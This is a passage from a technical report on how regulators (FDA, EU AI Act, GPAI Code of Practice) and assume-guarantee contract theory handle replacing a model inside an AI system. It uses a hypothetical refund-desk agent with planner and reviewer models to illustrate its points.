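The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, one of which is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. If the retraining achieves this, the manufacturer needs no new submission. In another version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's stated uses,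 but the manufacturer has to apply again because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

A third case concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer makes the change it had planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (what counts as a correct answer) from the one in its protocol. That also requires a new submission, so the advance approval covers a change only if it is tested the way the protocol specifies.

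Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

### Could a plan cover a different foundation model?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The FDA's 2024 guidance doesn't mention replacing one foundation model with another, but it doesn't rule it out either. In its hypothetical examples, manufacturers retrain their own models or connect them to new equipment.

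In one of those examples, a program that analyzes photographs of skin lesions has a plan that lets it run on additional smartphones and tablets. The plan sets a minimum specification for the camera and a minimum performance for the program, rather than naming the devices. A manufacturer could try the same approach with language models by asking the FDA to approve any model that passes a stated set of tests. The FDA also accepts that retraining can involve changes to a model's architecture, if the manufacturer justifies them.

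The comparison with cameras is limited because a few measurements describe most of what matters about a camera, and nobody has a comparable list for a language model that talks to patients. The buyer of a hosted model also can't meet some of the protocol's requirements. For example, the buyer didn't choose the training data, so it can't easily show that the data excluded its test cases. A plan for exchanging models seems feasible where the model has a narrow job with measurable outputs, such as extracting a number from a sentence, but it would be much harder to write one for open conversation.

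The nearest authorized example is UpDoc, which the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes as software for managing the medication of adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and authorized a change control plan with it. The agency told the company that changes consistent with the plan need no new notification, but that a major change in intended use requires one. Whether UpDoc may switch to a different language model under the plan depends on the changes the plan lists.

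According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company calls its product the first device software to use language models that talk to patients. That claim seems to conflict with a MedTech Dive report that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the consultancy Innolitics concludes from public documents that the conversation is separate from the dosing, which follows rules that clinicians configure.

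If that is right, tests of the dosing rules would still be valid after a change of language model, just as the refund desk's payment tests are after a change of planner. But the model would still turn a patient's words into the numbers that the rules use, so if it records a blood sugar reading wrongly, correct rules can produce the wrong dose.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA starts from the premise that these devices can change through their model, prompts, guardrails or user interface. Many run on another company's model, and the device maker knows little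 about that model's training data or architecture.

Under the FDA's proposal, a manufacturer would test a modified device on the same capabilities it tested before approval, and a change control plan would be one way to arrange this. Innolitics notes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* that the FDA asks a separate question about updates to third-party foundation models, because the model's vendor, rather than the device maker, may start the change.

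The FDA also raises the possibility that a foundation model's developer could file information about the model with the agency. This might help with facts that a device maker cannot obtain, such as details of the training data. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorize the model for use in any device, and that each device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

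### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets requirements for risk management, accuracy and human oversight, among others. The organization that uses the system is the deployer.

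Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* text requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system and nobody distributes it further.

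Changing the model usually leaves the system's purpose unchanged, so whether the change counts as a substantial modification depends on compliance. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, but the recital that explains the rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, covers any change that "may affect" it. A provider relying on the definition could test the new model, find that the system still complies, and conclude that no substantial modification has taken place. Under the recital's wording, uncertainty about compliance before testing would be enough to make the change a substantial modification.

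The recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, and a new language model will often change a system's behavior more than a new operating system would. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but can't override its articles. Even so, a cautious provider would treat an unplanned change of model as substantial.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after its release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. Planning such changes might therefore avoid a new assessment. The exemption doesn't obviously cover replacing a model, since Recital 128 describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas a company that swaps one supplier's model for another's makes the change itself.

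The EU AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns. A provider could therefore describe a future model replacement in that assessment, along with the tests the new model must pass. The main objection to this reading is that it would make the separate exemption for learning systems largely redundant. The reading is reasonable, but relying on it without a regulator's agreement would be risky.

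A deployer that replaces a model can take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, if the system remains high-risk. The original provider has to cooperate but is no longer the provider of that system. So a company that buys a recruitment agent and replaces its planner could become responsible for assessing the whole agent, including parts it didn't write.

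For recruitment and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, which makes the requirement less demanding than it sounds. Article 43(4) also does not specify which tests must be repeated, so a provider could presumably reuse results from its tests of unchanged code if it could show why they still apply.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU's 2026 Omnibus regulation, which entered into force on July 27, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

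Deciding on refunds for an online shop is not one of the listed uses, so the refund desk needs no conformity assessment, even when its planner is replaced. If the company used the same design to screen job applicants, a new planner would not change the system's purpose but might change its accuracy. Unless the provider had planned for the change, the whole system would probably need a new assessment.

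### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

The third rule, which is about the models themselves, comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission notes that this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks, such as a model's potential to help someone build a biological weapon.

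A signatory can do less of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model should already have been through the Code's process, and the signatory needs to know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
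- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference between the models would foreseeably increase the risk.

The second condition favors lower scores because these benchmarks measure capabilities that could be dangerous. The rule therefore suits a smaller or cheaper relative of an existing model better than a more capable successor.

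A qualifying model can be exempt from independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

The developer has to choose relevant benchmarks and decide which differences are material, even though it benefits if the model qualifies. The condition about known differences is also easier to meet if the developer looks less closely, because it will know of fewer. The benchmarks limit this problem only for the capabilities they measure.

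The shop doesn't develop models, so it couldn't use this rule for its planner. Even if the planner's developer used the rule and correctly concluded that the new model posed no greater risk of helping with a biological weapon, the shop would still have to measure how often its reviewer catches the new planner's mistakes.

### What triggers new evidence under each rule

Aviation may eventually supply a fourth rule. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning since 2019. Its planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development and certification of aeronautical products that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in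 June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development. Supporting documents are due later, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a June 2027 target for one on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A draft gives an aircraft maker no settled basis for deciding which evidence to keep after changing a model. Even when finished, the standard would not apply to refunds, because it covers only aeronautical products.

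The other three rules compare as follows.

| | FDA change control plan | EU substantial modification | EU "similarly safe or safer" models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers new evidence | A new intended use, or a possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness. Planned changes still need the tests in the protocol. | A new purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance | A new model, with less work if it meets the conditions |
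| Who produces it | The device manufacturer | The provider, or whoever becomes the provider by making the change | The model's developer |
| What it covers | The whole device | The whole AI system | The model, for one systemic risk at a time |
| The refund desk's planner | Does not apply, since the desk is not a medical device | Does not apply, since refunds are not a high-risk use | Does not apply to the shop; might apply to the planner's developer |

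Under the FDA's rule and the AI Act, whether a new model triggers further requirements depends on its effect on safety, compliance or purpose. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter rule for banks, under which any change of model version suspends an agent. The legal rules are more flexible, but someone, usually the company that wants to make the change, has to judge a new model's likely effect before there is much evidence about it. An authorized FDA plan reduces this problem, because the agency has reviewed the tests and pass marks before anyone knows how the new model will score.

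### A change plan for the refund desk

The FDA's plan would be the most useful of the three for the shop to copy voluntarily. The description of modifications could be a single sentence stating that a different model takes the planner's role with the same instructions, tools and permissions. The impact assessment would cover the reviewer and the human approvers, because both depend on what the planner writes. The protocol would contain the tests, and the shop would set the pass marks before seeing any results from a new model.

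Comparing each version with the original is particularly useful when a system's models change every year or so. Suppose the desk starts with a violation rate of 0.10% on its privacy claim, and the shop accepts any planner that adds no more than 0.02 percentage points to the previous rate. Three replacements could raise the rate to 0.12%, 0.14% and 0.16%. Each would pass the comparison with its predecessor, but the last would exceed the shop's limit of 0.15%. A comparison with the original desk, or with the fixed limit, would show the problem.

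The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will determine the size of their tests, and here the shop may be in for an unpleasant surprise. If it sees no violations in n independent test runs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.15% only when

(1 − 0.0015)^n ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 2,000 runs. But a desk with a true rate of 0.10%, which is good enough, would get through 2,000 runs without a violation only about 14% of the time. The shop would usually reject a satisfactory planner. To avoid this it needs a considerably larger test that allows for a few violations, and the number has to be in the plan from the start. Otherwise there will be a strong temptation to excuse the first few failures.

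Under the FDA's approach, a device manufacturer can leave out a change that fails and go on selling the previous version. The shop can do the same if it chose to replace the planner, but not if the old model's provider is about to retire it. Its plan therefore also needs to cover what happens if no new planner passes in time. The simplest option is to turn the planner off and send every refund to staff. This will be slow and expensive, so the shop should work out beforehand how many cases its staff can handle in a day.

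## When a component can be replaced without redoing the system argument

Under a change plan like the FDA's, the shop tests the whole refund desk every time it replaces the planner. The theory of assume-guarantee contracts sets out conditions under which the shop could test only the new planner and keep the rest of its safety case. Engineers who use the theory reason from each component's contract, which states its assumptions and guarantees, instead of from the component itself.

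The theory began with methods for proving programs correct. In Floyd-Hoare logic, a precondition describes the state of a program before a command runs, and a postcondition describes the state afterwards. Bertrand Meyer popularized Design by Contract, a programming technique based on such pairs. In 1994 Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing worked out that one type of object can stand in for another when whatever programmers can prove about objects of the original type is also true of objects of the replacement type. Components that run side by side and keep influencing each other need a richer description. In the 2000s Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger popularized interface theories, which describe together what a component expects and what it does.

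*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) combines these and other approaches into one general theory. The theory is meant for companies such as car makers, which assemble products from many suppliers' parts. If every part satisfies its contract, the parts will function together even though the suppliers worked independently.

### What a contract is

In the theory, a behavior is the complete record of one run of the system. For the refund desk, that record consists of the customer's message, the data the models read, the proposal, the verdict, any payment and the log entry. The theory treats a component as the set of all behaviors it allows, whatever the other components do.

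A contract is a pair C = (A, G) of such sets. The assumption A contains the behaviors in which the surroundings do what the component needs, and the guarantee G contains those in which the component does its job. A component M satisfies C if every behavior that M allows and that lies in A also lies in G:

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

For the planner's privacy contract, A might contain the runs in which the login system attaches the right customer's record to the message, and G the runs in which the planner's output includes nobody else's personal data. If the login system attaches the wrong record and the planner copies an address from it, a customer's privacy has been violated, but the planner has not broken its contract, because the run is outside A.

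*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents contracts of this kind for agents that use tools. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. Because the two are separate, an investigator can tell whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. A customer's refund request belongs in the guarantee rather than the assumption, as the trigger for a duty that the agent must then carry out.

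The component has no obligations outside A, so engineers can enlarge G to include every behavior outside A (written ¬A) without changing which components satisfy the contract. After this step, called saturation, a component M satisfies the contract exactly when M ⊆ G. From here on, G means the enlarged guarantee.

Refinement compares two contracts. C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

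A contract C′ refines a contract C if it allows every environment that C allows and permits no behavior that C's guarantee rules out. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) uses Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that this definition captures substitution. This means that C′ refines C exactly when both every component that satisfies C′ also satisfies C and every environment that is acceptable for C is acceptable for C′.

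Two contracts also combine into one for the pair of components. The combined guarantee is G1 ∩ G2, and the combined assumption is

(A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2).

The second half of this formula lets one component's guarantee satisfy the other's assumption. Suppose the reviewer assumes that every proposal names an order, and the planner guarantees this. A run in which a proposal names no order would violate the planner's guarantee, so it falls in the second half, and the pair doesn't need anything else to ensure that proposals name orders.

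Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) represented each component by a set of contracts, so that engineers could treat different aspects separately. The planner might have one contract for privacy and another for escalation.

### Why substitution works

Let M1, …, Mn be the components of the refund desk and G1, …, Gn their guarantees. Let E be the set of behaviors that customers and outside systems make possible, and P the set of behaviors that meet a safety claim. When the components run together, only behaviors that all of them allow can happen, so the behaviors of the desk are E ∩ M1 ∩ … ∩ Mn. Suppose that the shop has established two facts:

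- Every component satisfies its contract, so Mi ⊆ Gi for each i.
- The contracts together imply the safety claim, so E ∩ G1 ∩ … ∩ Gn ⊆ P.

The shop now replaces M1 with a new component N that satisfies the same contract, so N ⊆ G1. Then

E ∩ N ∩ M2 ∩ … ∩ Mn ⊆ E ∩ G1 ∩ G2 ∩ … ∩ Gn ⊆ P.

The claim still holds. The proof uses only one fact about N, that it satisfies the contract, so the shop needs new evidence only for that. If N's developer has shown that N satisfies a refinement of the contract, that is also enough, because the refined guarantee lies inside G1.

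For the refund limit, the result explains why the shop could keep its tests of the payment code. The payment code's contract assumes that only staff can create approvals, and guarantees that no single refund above 100 euros goes out without a valid approval. The permissions allow payments to leave only through this code. The limit therefore holds whatever the planner does, so the planner's contract for this claim can allow any behavior, and every planner satisfies it.

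The privacy claim needs a contract that restricts what the planner does, such as the one about other people's data. The shop would have to test the new planner against that contract, but if all the premises held, it could reuse its other evidence.

The result preserves the safety claim but doesn't ensure that the desk remains useful. A planner that sent every case to staff would satisfy many safety contracts. *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) therefore uses contracts to establish progress as well as safety, meaning that the system eventually does what it should.

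### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Sending every case to staff could also make the desk less safe. Suppose the shop's approvers reliably spot bad refunds when they see 40 cases a day, but start approving without checking when they see 400. Their contract should include an assumption about workload, but under the old planner the number never rose above 30, so nobody wrote the assumption down. A new planner that escalates far more often could then satisfy its own contract and still make the approvers unreliable.

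The shop has applied the substitution result to a contract that its approvers never satisfied. They could meet the guarantee only under an assumption that the contract omitted, so this case does not contradict the result.

Benveniste and colleagues regard such omissions as common. Designers often rely on hidden assumptions about other parts of a system, and incomplete descriptions of how a part will be used repeatedly cause rework between manufacturers and suppliers. The missing details include failure rates, interference through shared resources and the limits of normal operation. They think the most valuable thing contracts do is probably to make people state their assumptions. The approvers' workload is a shared resource of this kind, and a shop would probably have found it by asking what would make its approvers worse at their job.

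Assumptions about a model's output are harder to state. Schuler's *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* proposes a "seam contract" for each point at which ordinary software treats a model's output as a fact or an instruction. The contract would specify the data format, a versioned set of rules and assumptions, a monitor, and a record of decisions. A program can check some of the assumptions on every run, such as whether a timestamp is recent. Others have to be checked statistically, such as whether a model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence.

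Schuler would allow engineers to limit retesting after a replacement only if the relevant assumptions have not changed or someone has recorded the changes and traced their effects. This is a plan for a doctoral project and has no results yet, but the condition is right. The refund desk would struggle to meet it, since the shop can't list everything its approvers rely on in the planner's summaries.

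Some requirements cannot be handled this way at all. Mirto and colleagues point out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context, whereas classical testing expects explicit properties of inputs and outputs. It may not be possible to specify a language model's behavior tightly enough for a contract, but the substitution result has weaknesses even where the contracts are perfectly clear.

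### Circular assumptions

Suppose the shop adds a file of notes about each customer. The planner reads the notes before it writes a proposal, and the reviewer saves a new note after each approval. Their contracts are:

- **Planner:** if the notes contain only this customer's data, so does the proposal.
- **Reviewer:** if the proposal contains only this customer's data, so do the notes.

It is tempting to conclude that the proposal and the notes are both clean, since each component provides what the other assumes. But let D be the set of runs with clean proposals and F the set with clean notes. The two enlarged guarantees are D ∪ ¬F and F ∪ ¬D, and their intersection is

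(D ∩ F) ∪ (¬D ∩ ¬F).

This includes runs in which both are contaminated. If the notes contain another customer's address, the planner may copy it into the proposal and the reviewer may copy it back into the notes, and neither would break its contract by doing so.

The argument becomes sound if the shop takes account of time. Suppose the notes start empty, each proposal depends only on earlier notes, and each note only on earlier proposals. Then the first proposal is clean, so the first note is clean, so the second proposal is clean, and so on. Ben-Hafaiedh and colleagues give a condition under which engineers can use circular reasoning to check refinement between contracts. Westman and Nyberg (2018) use a graph of how a hierarchy of contracts fits together to derive sufficient conditions for reasoning about a system from the contracts of its parts.

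Replacing the planner can undermine this argument because the new planner inherits the old one's notes, so the file no longer starts empty. If the old planner ever let another customer's address into the file, the new planner could satisfy its contract on every run and still send that address to the wrong person. The shop should check or delete the notes before the switch.

### Why refinement can break secrecy

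The contracts described so far classify each run separately as acceptable or unacceptable. Some kinds of secrecy depend on how possible runs compare with each other, so a component can violate them even when each of its runs is acceptable.

Suppose someone buys a gift from the shop, and the friend who received it writes in to return it. The planner can read the buyer's store-credit balance. The planner's contract forbids mentioning the balance in the reply, but lets the reply open with either "Thank you for your message" or "Thanks for getting in touch". The old planner chose between these at random. The new planner uses the first when the buyer's balance is above 50 euros, and the second otherwise.

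| Buyer's balance | Openings from the old planner | Openings from the new planner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 euros | Either | "Thank you for your message" |
| 50 euros or less | Either | "Thanks for getting in touch" |

The contract permits every reply the new planner gives. The new planner's behaviors are a subset of the old one's, so it also satisfies every other contract of the form (A, G) that the old planner satisfied. But a friend who has noticed the pattern can now tell from the greeting whether the buyer's balance is above 50 euros.

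The old planner satisfied generalized non-interference, a security property that here means any greeting a customer could receive is possible whatever the secret balance is. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) explains that proving a violation requires finding two runs such that no run with the first run's secret input produces the second run's public output. The new planner has such a pair in any high-balance run and a low-balance run that opens with "Thanks for getting in touch", because no high-balance run opens that way. The property requires certain runs to be possible, so removing permitted behavior can violate it.

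A stricter property, plain non-interference, requires the public output to be the same whatever the secret is. *Hypercontracts* (2021) notes that non-interference is "downward-closed", so it survives the removal of behaviors. Ordinary contracts still cannot express it, because a single run never shows whether a different secret would have changed the output. *Hypercontracts* extends contract theory to cover such properties. The old planner didn't satisfy non-interference either, since its greeting varied at random. The shop could make the greeting satisfy it by having ordinary code insert one fixed sentence, but the planner would still write the rest of the reply.

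Even the stated version of generalized non-interference only concerns what is possible, not how likely it is. If the new planner used the first greeting for 90% of high balances and 10% of low ones, all four combinations of balance and greeting would remain possible. But if half of all buyers had high balances, a friend who guessed the balance level from the greeting would be right nine times out of ten.

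A tester who reads replies one at a time won't find any of these leaks. The shop has to send the new planner the same message many times with different balances and compare the replies. Evidence from the old planner doesn't help, because whether the pattern appears depends on the model.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

Nobody can show that a language model satisfies a privacy contract on every run. Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay extended contract theory to systems with random behavior, so that a component can satisfy a contract with a certain probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues apply this idea to language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026).

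Their example is a service robot that visits residents' rooms and brings water. One layer of checks compares the robot's plan with the user's intent and with policy. The next determines whether the current surroundings are ones in which the robot may act, and the last watches its movements. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption of the next. If G1, G2 and G3 now stand for the events that the three guarantees hold, the chain rule of probability gives

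Pr(all hold) = Pr(G1) × Pr(G2 | G1) × Pr(G3 | G1 and G2).

The second factor is the probability that G2 holds in runs where G1 holds, and the third is similar. If engineers know only the separate failure rates v1, v2 and v3 in the assembled system, they can still use a bound:

Pr(all hold) ≥ 1 − (v1 + v2 + v3).

This bound holds whether or not the layers fail independently, and when failures are rare it is only slightly higher than the rate independence would give. For three layers with hypothetical failure rates of 0.1% each, the bound on the system's failure rate is 0.3%, compared with 0.2997% under independence.

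Independence matters much more for the refund desk's reviewer because it is a backup. The desk violates the privacy claim only if the planner errs and the reviewer misses the error. Suppose the shop knows that a new planner errs in 1% of runs and that the reviewer missed 5% of errors in an old test. If the old miss rate still applied, the violation rate would be 1% × 5% = 0.05%. Without that assumption, the shop knows only that the rate is no higher than the planner's 1%. The shop accepts at most 0.15%, so its decision depends on whether the old miss rate still applies.

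There are good reasons to doubt that it does. An ambiguous customer message can mislead both models, and when the planner errs, a convincing but wrong explanation from it makes the other model more likely to miss the error.

Bensalem and colleagues present their architecture in a position paper that leaves important problems open, including how to estimate these probabilities from runs that are not independent and how contracts should degrade when conditions drift after deployment. A replacement is a particularly abrupt change in conditions, because every proposal the reviewer reads now comes from a different source.

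### How a safer planner can make the desk less safe

The earlier refund desk example shows where the substitution argument goes wrong. In that example's invented figures, the new planner erred half as often as the old one, but the violation rate doubled because the reviewer missed a larger share of the new planner's errors.

The reviewer's model and instructions are the same in both cases, but its miss rate can still quadruple. To see how, suppose the reviewer catches every obvious error and half of the subtle ones, no matter which planner made them. The figures below are also invented.

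| Per 1,000 runs | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 18 | 6 |
| Subtle errors | 2 | 4 |
| Total errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 1 | 2 |
| Share of errors missed | 5% | 20% |
| Violation rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The new planner makes a third as many obvious errors as the old one, but those were never a danger because the reviewer caught them all. It also makes twice as many subtle errors, which are the ones that get past the reviewer.

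Evidence about an unchanged component can stop being valid when another component is replaced. The substitution result requires the reviewer to satisfy its contract in every environment its assumption allows, including with planners that don't exist yet, and the reviewer's catch rate on one planner's proposals can't establish that.

The shop could repair the contract by making it hold for any planner. In this example the reviewer never misses more than half of any kind of error, so the contract could guarantee a miss rate of at most 50%. That guarantee would still hold after the replacement, but it is weak. To keep violations below 0.15%, the shop would need a planner that errs in at most 0.3% of runs, and both planners err far more often than that.

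A more useful contract would state a separate miss rate for each kind of error. If p1 and p2 are the shares of runs with obvious and subtle errors, and m1 and m2 are the reviewer's miss rates for them, the violation rate is

v = p1 × m1 + p2 × m2.

The shop could then keep its old measurements of m1 and m2 and measure only p1 and p2 for the new planner. The figures in the table give 0.6% × 0 + 0.4% × 50% = 0.2%, which is correct. The shop would reject the new planner without testing the reviewer again.

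But this works only if the new planner's subtle errors are as hard to spot as the old one's. The shop can't know that in advance, and the new planner may make a kind of error that isn't on the list. Separate miss rates are therefore a good way to reject a planner early, but before accepting one, the shop should run the reviewer on a sample of that planner's own errors.

### A contract for any vision network

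In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate a component's contract from the rest of the system, whereas engineers usually choose a contract and then check whether it is strong enough. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the center line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, estimates from a camera image the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

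The researchers leave out the camera and the network, which are too complex to model exactly, and analyze the controller and the aircraft's movements. In the simplest version they divide distance and angle into three ranges each, so a network can report nine different positions. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Confirm that the aircraft is always safe if the network's estimates are perfect. This exposes mistakes in the controller itself.
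2. Now allow the network to report anything at all, and mark every state in which the aircraft breaks one of the two rules.
3. Work backwards and mark the states from which no later estimate can prevent an error.
4. Keep only the sequences of estimates that can never lead to a marked state.

The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, so called because it restricts the network no more than necessary. If the assumption can refer to both the true position and the estimates, a camera and network keep the aircraft safe if and only if they satisfy it. A stricter contract would reject some networks that are safe in this system.

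The network doesn't have to be accurate to satisfy this assumption. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 meters to the right of the line and has turned more than 11.66 degrees further right. Three of the nine possible estimates are then acceptable because they all make the controller turn left. One of them places the aircraft near the center of the taxiway. An ordinary accuracy score would count two of the three as errors.

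The assumption was also small enough to be practical. In the simplest version, it had 7 states, while the model of the controller and the aircraft had 99. With 303 possible estimates, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a MacBook Air.

This calculation does not depend on a particular network, so engineers who replace TaxiNet can keep the assumption and check the new network against it. If they change the controller, they have to recalculate the assumption.

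Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network meets the assumption, because the network is so complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They suggest testing the network instead, which provides evidence but no guarantee, or monitoring its estimates during operation. A monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it needs a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates.

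Tests of this monitor used two versions of the network and a model of the network's errors drawn from 11,108 images. Both versions had the same safety guarantee, because the monitor stops the system when the estimates violate the assumption. Over a long enough run, a stop became almost certain for both, but its probability rose much more slowly for the more accurate network. A replacement that performs worse would therefore cause more interruptions instead of making the aircraft unsafe, provided the model of the controller and aircraft is correct.

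The refund desk's planner can write an unlimited variety of sentences, so the shop has no comparable way to calculate a privacy contract for it. But the method does work for the order number and amount in each proposal. Suppose the shop extends its refund limit to the total refunded on each order, so that split refunds count too, but leaves the payment code unchanged. The weakest assumption on the planner is then that the refunds it gets through without valid human approval never total more than 100 euros on any order. The shop could check any new planner against this rule by keeping a running total for each order. It would be better to put the running total into the payment code, because the limit would then hold for every planner without testing any of them.

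## Whether language-model behavior can be specified tightly enough

The running total of refunds makes a good contract because it is numeric and a program can check it. The shop's other requirements vary a good deal in how exactly they can be stated.

| Kind of requirement | Refund desk example | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Every proposal contains an order number, an amount in euros and one of four decisions | A short program reads the proposal |
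| Permitted tool calls | The planner may open the order it is handling and no others | The permission system refuses anything else |
| Rules over sequences of actions | Once a case has a fraud flag, no money moves until a member of staff releases it | A program reads the log in order and tracks each case |
| Judgments | The planner escalates suspected fraud | A person or another model reads the case and forms an opinion |

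For the first three kinds, two competent programmers would write checks that nearly always agree, but for the last, two experienced staff members might disagree about whether a customer who reports three missing parcels in a year is dishonest or unlucky.

Many requirements mix these kinds. The escalation claim combines a judgment about fraud with a rule that staff see the case before any money moves. Separating them helps because ordinary code can enforce the rule for any planner. For the privacy claim, permissions can stop the planner from opening other customers' records, but a gift order contains two people's data, and deciding what the recipient may learn takes judgment.

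The shop should probably do this sorting by hand. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which rules an automatic checker can decide, using rules from the EU AI Act and from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. A more detailed rubric with worked examples reduced the share of contested rules by 30.9 percentage points for the Act and 19.6 for FINRA. But the answers on the rules it settled were right only 57.7% of the time, while always answering "decidable" would have been right 74.6% of the time. With eight different but equally correct worked examples, the answers were right on 75.9% of the rules those examples settled.

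### What an Agent Behavioral Contract contains

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes a format for writing down what a whole agent must do. A contract is a tuple C = (P, I, G, R):

- P contains the preconditions, which must be true before the agent starts. At the refund desk, the customer must have logged in.
- I contains the invariants, which must stay true at every step, such as "the conversation contains no other customer's data".
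- G contains the governance policies, which restrict actions, such as "never propose more than the customer paid".
- R is the recovery mechanism, which says what to do about certain violations. If a reply is rude, for instance, the software can ask the model to rewrite it.

Invariants and policies can be hard or soft. Violating a hard one even once breaks the contract, but an agent may briefly violate a soft one if it recovers in time.

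Language models sometimes fail, so Bhardwaj defines (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. Over sessions of a fixed length that start with the preconditions met, each of these statements must hold with probability at least p:

- Every hard rule holds at every step.
- Whenever the share of soft rules that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent must break no hard rules in at least 99% of sessions. In at least 99% of sessions, it must also recover within three steps whenever it breaks more than a tenth of its soft rules.

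Recovery makes a large difference over long sessions. Suppose an agent complies with probability q at each step, independently of the others. The probability that it complies for T steps is q^T, which for q = 0.99 and T = 100 is only 37%. If recovery succeeds with probability r after each violation, the probability that the agent recovers from all of them is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r),

which is 95% for r = 0.95. But this helps only with violations that the agent can undo. The shop can replace a rude reply with a polite one, but it can't make a customer forget an address.

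A contract in this format can include judgments, such as a tone score or a personal-data flag. Bhardwaj's software checks these fields, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that a separate program or model has to fill them in. The shop could write an exact rule, such as "if the fraud flag is on, escalate", but the difficulty would then lie in deciding when to set the flag. If the planner sets it, a new planner may set it differently.

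### The drift bound and the composition theorem

Bhardwaj also tries to bound how far an agent drifts from its contract during a session. The drift score D lies between 0 and 1 and combines the share of broken rules with a measure of how much the agent's mix of actions has changed from a reference mix. The theorem assumes that D follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is a constant push away from the contract, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ sets the size of the random noise W. In the long run D averages α/γ, and the probability that it exceeds this average by η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

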